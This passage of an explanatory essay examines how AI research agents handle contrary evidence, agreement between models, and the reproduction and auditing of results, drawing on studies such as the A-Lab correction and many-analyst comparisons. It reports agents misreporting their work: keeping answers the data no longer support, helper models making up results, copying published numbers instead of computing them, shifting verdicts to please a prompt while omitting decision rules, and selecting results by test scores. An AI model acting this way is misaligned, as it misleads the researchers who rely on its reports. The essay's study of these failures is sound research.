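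The 68% for ignored evidence is probably too high as well. It depends on links that are missing from the annotations, and Sonnet was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about. Sonnet also read each record in short overlapping stretches, so it could easily have missed a link between distant steps. Three experts reviewed the annotations of 25 runs and agreed with nearly all of them, but checking the labels and links Sonnet had made would not necessarily reveal the ones it had missed.

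Sonnet, the best of the three at the tasks, left evidence unused most often, perhaps because it collected more and so had more to leave unused. The agents may also have lost some evidence, because the software cut earlier observations to 100 characters when a run became too long for the model to read.

The category behind the 53% covers any hypothesis that the agent did not go on to test, even one that the evidence suggested. Science News is therefore too harsh in describing it as claims made without any supporting evidence. In one example, Sonnet inferred part of a molecule's structure from a spectrum and went straight on to the next measurement. Human chemists presumably do this all the time, but Ríos-García and colleagues compared the agents with an ideal of scientific reasoning, not with records of chemists at work.

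### Reversing the data

A cleaner test ensures that agents encounter contrary evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) reports an experiment in which agents answered questions about biological data. The researchers then edited the data so that they no longer supported the original answer or supported a different one. As a control, they made harmless edits, such as renaming genes and changing their order. Agents gave the same answer after harmless edits 98% of the time, as often as when they repeated the task with no edits. The other edits therefore had a real effect on the answers.

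When the data supported a different answer, agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Removing the supporting evidence had less effect than it should have. Agents often reported that the data did not support an answer, then gave the original answer anyway. Without that evidence, agents running on Claude models still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit.

Some of this may be good judgement. If a dataset contradicted well-established biology, many human scientists would suspect the dataset. A benchmark question may also push an agent to answer when it otherwise wouldn't. But an agent that answers from background knowledge should not present the answer as a finding from the data. If it does this with a false effect already in the literature, every new dataset will seem to confirm the effect, whatever the data show.

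### Discovering the laws of invented worlds

An agent can't fall back on background knowledge in a world where that knowledge is wrong. Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, built five such worlds. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes them as simple versions of chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects. Each world has about five hidden rules, which make experiments come out quite differently than they would on Earth.

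Their agent, Albert, uses one language model in several roles. An explorer makes the first observations with three to six virtual instruments. A theorist proposes competing hypotheses, a director chooses one to test, and a technician runs the experiment. The last three repeat their work until the director decides the theory is complete or until 24 hours have passed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25, a score of 0.72 on ARIA's scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16, or 0.64. Rowstron and Chadha also tested earlier models, going back to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and report that scores rose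 significantly over the six months to June 2026.

This rise is encouraging, because a model can find these rules only by trusting measurements over what it learned in training. It's less clear that newer models are better at giving up their own claims, because only the best of Albert's three runs in each world counted. A model that found one rule in each of the first two runs and four in the third would score four.

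More importantly, Albert doesn't penalize false rules. Rowstron and Chadha point out that a model that finds three rules and invents two more may score the same as a model that finds three and stops, even though two-fifths of the first model's claims would be false. A model could even keep a rule that its own experiments had refuted without losing any points. Rowstron and Chadha want to add a penalty for false rules, which would make Albert a much better test of whether agents give up refuted claims. They could presumably also count the false rules in the theories that models have already submitted.

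### Two projects that ended in negative results

Kirgis and colleagues examined what agents claimed in the two machine-learning projects whose papers the original authors rejected. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model in mid-2026 that now has a successor. One project was about controlling the personas a language model adopts. The other was to design a detector that warns when the data fed to a model for analysing tables have changed in character.

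Before seeing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what they expected. Seven of the 11 who answered thought the agent would p-hack or cherry-pick its results, and four thought it would misreport or lie about whether an experiment had worked.

When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code, they found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. To their surprise, both agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when experiments went badly. The agent on the persona project had planned to show that traits trained into a model carry over to behaviour outside the training, but gave this up after an early test found no effect. It later compared its approach with a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

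Copies of the model also helped the agents with parts of the work. These helpers made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. It had been specifically instructed to double-check their work, so this does not show that it would have done so unprompted.

These agents were criticized for giving up too easily. The agent designing the detector considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The agent on the persona project planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

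Some of Kirgis's collaborators compared this to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a good score without doing what its designers wanted. A negative result may have been the quickest way to finish a paper. Kirgis and colleagues did not count it as reward hacking, because they used the term only for papers that got a high score with a marketable but unsupported result.

Giving up a claim too early leads to the opposite of Blondlot's error: rejecting real effects. Shechtman's claim to have found quasicrystals survived because he kept checking it for two years. An agent that tests an idea once, on a small dataset, and then moves on will rarely defend a false effect, but it will also abandon many real ones.

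The agents were also much less willing to abandon their negative results. An AI reviewer rejected every draft they sent it over some 15 rounds of revision. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and never went back to try a different approach. When new results seemed to reverse the negative finding about the detector, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake in them. It was right to check, but Nguyen's review suggests it had been less careful with the experiments that led to the negative finding.

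Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may have contributed, because it required the agents to produce a paper. When they repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, again from experiments that were too small. So two models from different companies behaved alike, but the evidence covers only two projects.

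### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

The best-known dispute over an automated discovery began before such agents were common. In November 2023 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They reported that in 17 days it had made 41 new materials out of 58 that computer calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. Robots mixed powders, baked them in furnaces, ground up the products and measured how they scattered X-rays.

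A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged. The resulting pattern of peaks can identify the crystal, but a baked powder often contains several crystals whose patterns overlap. Two machine-learning models, trained on the patterns of known crystals and on patterns calculated for the predicted ones, estimated which crystals were in each powder and in what proportions.

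Another program then checked their answer with Rietveld refinement, a standard method that adjusts a model of the crystals until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the predicted material seemed to make up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab counted the attempt as a success. Otherwise it tried another recipe, until none were left.

The danger is that a different material may fit the pattern just as well. A group including Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London re-read the A-Lab's patterns and posted a preprint, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024), less than six weeks after the original paper came out. In the published version, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*,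 concluded that none of the materials was new. They found one or more problems in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes:

| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were in the predicted order | 24 |
| Very poor match between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
| The structure used for the match was not the predicted one | 8 |
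| The material was already in the standard database of crystals | 3 |

The most common problem comes from the calculations used to predict materials. They can't easily represent a position in a crystal that is sometimes magnesium and sometimes nickel, so they give each metal its own positions. In real crystals, similar metals often mix at random. The A-Lab paper claimed a new material made of magnesium, nickel and oxygen in which the two metals took regular positions. That arrangement would have produced an extra peak at an angle of about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. The spacing of the atoms fit a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists had studied for years.

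Five of the other materials appeared to be disordered compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

In eight cases, the A-Lab's researchers had themselves replaced the predicted structure with a disordered one. This improved the match, but most of the disordered materials were already in the database, so they could not be claimed as new.

Leeman and colleagues argued that anyone who announces a new material must also test whether known materials could explain the pattern. Looking only for a match with the prediction repeats the mistake of Wason's players, who tried only sequences that fitted their guess. Leeman and colleagues saw no sign in the A-Lab paper that its researchers had considered the known disordered compounds as an alternative. On that account, nobody had run the comparison that could have refuted the claim, so this was not a case of software keeping a claim against the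 evidence.

### The correction

Szymanski and colleagues, the A-Lab's researchers, answered in an *Author Correction* that Nature published in 2026, more than two years after the original paper. They say they meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one material because it had been in the software's training data, which left 40 successes out of 57. They re-read the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40. The other four were inconclusive because known materials could produce similar patterns.

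The correction also removed the word "novel" from the paper's title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. In the corrected paper, a partly disordered version of a predicted material counts as a success, which explains much of the remaining disagreement. The mixture of magnesium, nickel and oxygen can be a success by this standard even if it is an already known material by Leeman's. Both descriptions may be accurate, but only a new material would have justified the original headline. The copy of the corrected paper on PubMed Central, a public archive, still has a one-sentence summary crediting the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

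Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that other groups reached conclusions similar to Leeman's. The team also tried to make 34 predicted materials by melting the ingredients together. Most did not form as predicted, and ten came out as disordered versions. Only three were previously unreported compounds with a predicted ordered structure.

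Di Gianluca and colleagues had tried to exclude known materials from their list, mainly using the databases. A later, more thorough literature search showed that other scientists had already reported three of the group's compounds and had listed the composition of a fourth in 1974. So people can easily make the A-Lab's mistake about novelty too, though this group found theirs before publishing.

The A-Lab is still running. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a custom AI agent now interprets the results and proposes the next experiments, while people set the research direction and decide what to test. The lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The article does not give an error rate for the agent's interpretations. That rate matters more than the speed because each interpretation determines what the lab does next.

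### Why the results disagree

Newer models are probably part of the explanation. Sonnet 4.5 revised its hypotheses in about twice as many runs as GPT-4o, which was a year older. Albert's scores rose within months, and the agents that dropped their marketable claims ran on models from mid-2026. But GPT-OSS, which is about as old as Sonnet, revised its hypotheses in fewer runs than GPT-4o. And as recently as October 2026, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* found that agents often kept an answer after the data had been reversed.

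The task seems to matter at least as much. In the laboratory tasks, an agent had 20 to 40 model calls to produce an answer. If it rejected its best guess near the end, it might have had nothing to submit. Kirgis's agents had six days and could turn a failed idea into a paper about a negative result. Perhaps agents drop a claim when they can still finish the job without it. This would explain why Opus 4.8 quickly dropped its marketable claims but held on to its negative results, since by then it had no other paper to submit.

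Researchers could test this explanation by giving an agent the same chemistry task twice, once requiring an answer and once allowing it to report that every hypothesis had failed. If agents reject contradicted guesses much more often when they have that option, developers can fix part of the problem without a better model.

The evidence on instructions is mixed. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice between two ways of prompting agents and connecting them to tools accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. Giving agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs helped with procedural tasks, but on tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The researchers conclude that developers will have to change how they train the models.

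That conclusion seems premature, because the 1.5% measures how often agents succeeded, not how often they revised their beliefs, and both set-ups were simple. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a more demanding set-up, in which an agent must state its confidence in each hypothesis and link every change in confidence to a piece of evidence. Without these rules, an agent used 83% of its steps for tests and none for updating its beliefs. With them, the agent went through the full cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and revised belief.

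But an agent can report lower confidence in an answer and still submit it, as Sonnet did with the isopropyl ester after ruling it out in words. Under a stricter rule, the agent would state before each test which result would make it drop the hypothesis, and ordinary program code would block the final answer if that result occurred.

None of these experiments with language models lasted longer than six days, so they don't show whether an agent would defend a claim for years, as Blondlot did. An agent's commitment to a claim normally ends with the run, unless its notes go into the next one. A fresh copy can then look at the same evidence without having defended the claim. But people may keep defending an automated system's findings. Critics challenged the A-Lab's new materials in less than six weeks, and people were responsible for the rest of the delay before the correction.

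## Whether many agents count as many independent witnesses

Dozens of papers confirmed N-rays, but together they were weak evidence because the observers shared an expectation of what they would see. AI agents could confirm a false effect far more often. A researcher can have a hundred of them analyse a dataset in an afternoon. If 90 report an effect, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the agents make their mistakes independently, even though the agreement looks overwhelming.

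### What a crowd of agents is worth

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies to AI models:

effective number of witnesses = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. The n agents count as n witnesses if ρ is 0, because knowing one agent's error doesn't help you predict another's, and as one witness if ρ is 1, because they always err together. When each agent's error is partly its own and partly common to all of them, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the common part.

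Take 20 agents with ρ = 0.3:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20 / 6.7 = 3.0

If the correlation between agents is ρ = 0.3, 20 agents are worth about three independent ones. Increasing the number to a thousand raises this only to 3.3, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

The formula for the effective number comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single estimate. If the errors have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an average with that same variance.

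Correlation also makes agreement on yes-or-no questions weaker evidence. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true and each agent judges such hypotheses correctly 80% of the time. One agent's "yes" raises the chance to 80%. A second "yes" would raise it to 94% if the agents' errors were independent, but only to 89% if the errors had a correlation ρ of 0.3, because both agents would then be wrong 8.8% of the time instead of 4%.

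All this assumes that agents are right more often than not. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 98% of Gunsilius and colleagues' null datasets. Twenty copies analyzing such a dataset would nearly all report an effect that wasn't there, even if their errors were independent.

### What human teams do with one dataset

Human analysts don't always agree either. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same records of 146,028 player-referee pairs to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for the lightest-skinned, with a median of 1.31.

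The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise and prior beliefs did not readily explain the spread, and neither did the ratings they gave one another's methods. They had also commented on each other's plans before their final analyses, so they still disagreed after some discussion. The study has become a standard reference for people who doubt the credibility of social science, as Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) note in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*

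A larger study found even more disagreement. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The results ranged from large negative to large positive effects. The organisers coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variance in the results remained unexplained.

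Some of this may not be real disagreement. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. The data included at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, in areas from health care to pensions. Immigration could plausibly reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test. Both points seem right. The teams contradicted each other less than the headline result suggests, but someone who read only one team's paper would not know how much its result depended on the choice of measure.

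We also can't infer from the 73 teams' disagreement how many independent witnesses they were worth, because the spread between analysts reflects only the errors they make separately. If all 73 teams had misread a survey question in the same way, every estimate would have shifted, but the spread might have looked the same. Researchers need questions with known answers to measure ρ.

### The same prompt as a shared expectation

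Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the football data, data from a randomised trial of whether AI tools make programmers slower, and American election surveys. The agents used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The agents ran on four models from 2025. Unlike the human teams, they were told exactly which quantity to estimate, which removes much of the ambiguity that Engzell complained about.

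An AI auditor then read the full log of each of the 4,946 runs, looking for invented results and invalid methods, and passed 3,303 of them. The results of the runs that passed still differed. On the television question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the analyst's persona. Some agents got neutral instructions, some were told to approach the hypothesis as doubters or as believers, and others were told to search for the most favourable defensible analysis. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most aggressive persona than with the most sceptical one on the television question, and 66 points higher in the programming trial. Changing the agent from a doubter to a believer alone made a modest difference.

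The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive persona and 21% of those with the sceptical one. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it, because a biased search can end in a defensible analysis.

The largest gap came from a randomised trial, which is surprising because randomisation left the agents in Asher and colleagues' experiment little room to inflate an estimate. But if the p-value is already close to 0.05, a very small change in the estimate can flip the verdict. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the gaps differ because the underlying effects differ in strength.

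The value of ρ therefore depends on the instructions as well as the models. A hundred agents with the same slanted prompt share an expectation, as Blondlot's observers did. Researchers who report that 90 of 100 agents found an effect should publish the prompt, as Bertran and colleagues also recommend.

### Different methods, similar estimates

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI agents with people on the immigration question. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. The table shows the agents' results alongside those of 20 of the 73 human teams, drawn at random.

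| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications run | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significant, less support for social policy | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significant, more support for social policy | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Typical overlap between two specifications | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The overlap in the last row is the number of features that two specifications share, divided by the number that appear in either. The features are 174 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to include a given country. By this measure, Claude Code's specifications were as varied as the human teams', and it ran three times as many. Codex matched the human teams in the number of specifications, but its specifications were much more alike, so Alizadeh and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that it also matched human diversity.

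The two agents also resembled each other (a typical overlap of 0.55) more than either resembled the human teams (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). No agent's specification exactly matched a human one. Both agents rarely included Eastern Europe, though a quarter of the human teams did. So agents from two companies shared some habits that the human teams did not.

Despite these differences in method, the agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams. For attitudes to jobs, unemployment, income differences and old age, statistical tests could distinguish the two in only one of eight comparisons. On a scale that combined several attitudes, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction, apparently because they built the scale more uniformly than people did.

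Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the runs with a prompt describing the agent as a social scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and favours tougher immigration laws. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, if anything slightly away from the stated belief. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3, but these changes could easily be chance. Among the human teams, those with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

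This is some evidence that agents share fewer political biases than people do, or at least that a sentence in a prompt does not give them such a bias. It is consistent with the modest effect Bertran and colleagues found when they gave agents only an opinion about the hypothesis.

### How the verdicts came loose from the estimates

A third prompt told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. Codex did so in 5 runs, up from 3.

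An agent can do this without misreporting a number, because it has to summarise many estimates in one statement. A typical Claude Code run produced about 50 estimates, of which roughly ten were significantly negative and most of the rest showed no clear effect. Some of the plans contained a decision rule, such as declaring support only if at least four of six main estimates were negative and significant, which mixed results would usually fail. Without a rule, an agent can describe the ten favourable estimates, mention the others and conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis.

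Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing rules. Claude Code included an explicit rule in 11 of its 20 plans with the neutral prompt, but in only 8 of 20 with the third prompt. At least 10 of the 12 third-prompt runs without a rule supported the hypothesis.

But their counts show that writing down a rule was not enough. Under the third prompt, 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule did. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A few agents loosened their rules, and one relied on an estimate with a p-value of 0.10. More often, agents left the rule out of the write-up. Under the neutral prompt, ten conclusions quoted a rule set in advance, compared with only two under the third.

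An agent without a rule for deciding the verdict also doesn't necessarily favor the one the user wants. None of Codex's 20 neutral plans contained a rule, and only three did when it was told to look for support, yet its verdicts barely changed. The lack of a binding rule seems to have left both agents free to adjust their verdicts to suit the user, but only Claude Code did so. The obvious remedy is to fix the rule in advance and have program code apply it, so that the agent never chooses the verdict.

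People have a version of this problem. In the original study of 73 teams, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Nobody had told those teams which conclusion to reach, so we don't know whether people given the third prompt would have done better than Claude Code.

The 18 favourable verdicts from these runs reflect one instruction repeated 18 times, so they don't count as 18 independent witnesses. The estimates from the same runs are more useful. They roughly match what neutral agents found, so a reader who pooled them would not have been badly misled.

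### Different models, the same mistakes

Researchers have tested models from different companies on questions with known answers and found that combining them helps less than one might hope in getting independent witnesses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

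That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who misunderstand a question also tend to pick the same one. Kohli's experiment offers a rough human baseline. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Across three sets of questions, the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, and panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8.

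The human figure makes people look better than they were, though, because a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as the correct answer. More worryingly, when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

Those models are now old, but newer ones look no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers to a question was better:

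| Panel | Judges | Average ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and the five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Hard questions that everyone tends to get wrong seem to explain little of this. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how the small models did on each question, the correlation between leading models hardly changed.

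A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. The three leading models had an effective number of 1.4 judges, but their majority decision was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten small-model judges, whose effective number was 3.8. Adding the small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number, but the combined panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. The effective number measures how much agreement adds to a single judge's opinion, which matters less when each judge is already accurate.

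In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found much the same for pairs of models from different families. They read the judgements of 15 open models from their internal activity. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within one (9.8%). With another way of reading the activity, the share was higher across families (8.9%) than within one (8.4%).

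The arithmetic explains why diversity did so little. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, the share they both accept is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering p to 15% reduces them to 6.8%. Making checkers more accurate can therefore reduce shared errors more than making them less alike.

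Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They show each model a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is less than another and that it is greater. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. Researchers could similarly give separate agents a hypothesis and its reverse. The test misses models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so passing it is only weak evidence that models don't share errors.

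The average correlation also doesn't determine how often all the agents are wrong together. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half of all questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none, and ρ would be 0 either way. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The gap is based on only 17 problems, and the models may have failed them in different ways, but it suggests that the formula can overstate the value of large panels.

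All of these experiments used short questions. The value of ρ that matters most here is for complete data analyses in which the true effect is known, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Where independence holds and where it fails

Separate runs are good at showing how much a result depends on choices that an agent might have made differently. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund. When they estimated the trend in trading volume, agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. That choice accounted for 95% of the variation between agents, so on this question the 150 runs amounted to little more than two analyses, each repeated many times. Both results may be correct, because dollar volume can grow while share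 volume falls if the share price rises. A reader therefore learns more from seeing both than from seeing their average.

Repeated runs are much worse at revealing options that no agent considers. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none tried a method based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had used in an earlier study of similar questions. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the trend line. The choice of method can also depend on the model. To measure how efficient the market was, every Opus agent chose one kind of statistic and 87% of the Sonnet agents chose another, so running Opus alone would have hidden the second option. Codex and Claude Code, which come from different companies, found almost exactly the same trend where the question left little doubt about what to measure, such as the gap between buying and selling prices. This makes a quirk of one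 company's model an unlikely explanation for the trend.

Agents quickly lose their independence when they can see one another's work. In trial runs, some agents found other agents' files and copied them, so the researchers had to isolate each agent. Later, written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of results. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread by 80% to 99% among those that settled on the same kind of measure, mostly because they imitated the reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If they had found a good reason to prefer one measure, they would have moved toward it.

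A published finding can also influence agents through their training. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents reported the known result of the football study without analysing the data. Such a run repeats the original claim without adding evidence. The risk is greatest for famous effects, which are the ones people most want to check.

Even analysts who work independently share any sampling error in the data they all use. Agents can overlook this when they interpret their own work. In *NIBench* (2026), a set of brain-imaging tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 judged a claim to be supported partly because 94% of its alternative analyses were significant. But those analyses all used the same participants, and the agent's own interval for sampling uncertainty included zero. Narrowing that interval would have required scanning more people, not running more analyses on the same data.

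## Whether false results can be checked as fast as they are produced

Re-running the code exposes some mistakes immediately, but others come to light only when researchers scan more people, which takes time. Whether checking can keep pace with agents therefore depends on which kind of check would expose a false result.

| Kind of check | What it finds out | A result it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
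| Re-running the code | Whether the numbers follow from the data | Estimates that differ fivefold between statistical packages |
| Auditing the work | How the researchers arrived at the result they reported | A song that made students younger |
| Judging the design | Whether the study could have proved the claim wrong | The A-Lab's new materials |
| Collecting new data | Whether the effect appears again | Bem's precognition |

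### Re-running the code

Agents already reproduce published findings well. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Most tasks required the agent to report a particular number or read a figure. The researchers had run each paper's code three times by hand and kept only the results that matched the published ones every time. They also removed titles and authors' names from the files.

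Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62%. Much of the difficulty was that the original code needed software packages that were missing, or folders that existed only on its authors' computers. Claude Code fixed every such problem without help. Codex gave no answer on 18% of tasks, even with extra instructions on how to make repairs.

Claude Code got at least one answer wrong in 22% of the papers. To a journal, a wrong answer from the agent would look like a mistake in the paper, because nearly all the results in the test do reproduce. An editor would have to find out each time whether the agent or the author was at fault. Checking these cases is still far less work than re-running everything by hand.

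Ten of the 221 tasks had no answer because the authors had not posted the necessary data. The agent was supposed to respond "No Data" to these tasks. The table shows how often it did.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| All of these, and a request to match the paper | 70% | 60% |

The most striking figure here, Codex's fall from 90% to 60%, measures whether an agent admits that data are missing. This is a different skill from spotting a wrong result, which the ten tasks did not test because none contained a false effect. The sample is also small. With three runs of each task, Codex went from 27 correct responses out of 30 to 18.

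Claude Code's correct responses fell from 30 to 19 when it received the paper, and asking it to match the paper did not lower the number further. The main problem was that it could see the published numbers and copied them when it could not calculate them. Journals can blind the agent to those numbers by giving it only the data, the code and a table with empty cells, then having an ordinary program compare its results with the published ones.

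An agent may also be more likely to reach the expected answer if it knows which paper it is checking. On an older set of 28 social science papers, both agents got everything right when they could see titles and authors, but without them Claude Code's score fell to 89% and Codex's to 77%. The researchers suspect that the agents had been retrieving some answers instead of calculating them. But removing the names may also have broken some of the code, since Codex failed to produce an answer on 17% of tasks, up from none.

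### Auditing how a result was reached

Re-running an experiment can reproduce its result exactly even if somebody picked that result from a hundred others. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this kind of selection and related failures in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that do machine-learning research and write papers about it.

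Luo and colleagues needed a task that neither system could have seen in training, so they invented one. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule either accepts or rejects. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system must develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers had made the data themselves, they knew the best result a program could achieve without cheating.

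They tested for four failures:

| Failure | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Offer 20 datasets of undisclosed difficulty and ask for four | Usually took the first four on the list | Favoured easy ones if it could see earlier scores |
| Training on the test data | Mislabel some test data, which puts a ceiling on honest scores | Not found | Not found |
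| Reporting the more flattering measure | Offer two equally good measures and make one come out worse | Not found | Not found |
| Choosing results by their test scores | Swap the test scores of competing versions | Found | Found |

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both chose datasets badly, but in different ways. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, even though Luo and colleagues shuffled the list each time. This is a poor way to choose, but it does not favour good results. The AI Scientist v2 chose about evenly across five levels of difficulty when it could not see earlier scores. When it could see the best earlier score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

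Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the data they were supposed to use. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy of at least 97% where the mislabelled examples should have limited it to 70% or 80%. It had made up its own examples or used only some of those supplied, and its papers did not always disclose this. When they didn't, a reader would have had no reason to doubt the nearly perfect result.

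Agent Laboratory chose measures arbitrarily, but not to make its results look better. When the instructions listed one measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure made the results look worse.

### How choosing by test scores arises

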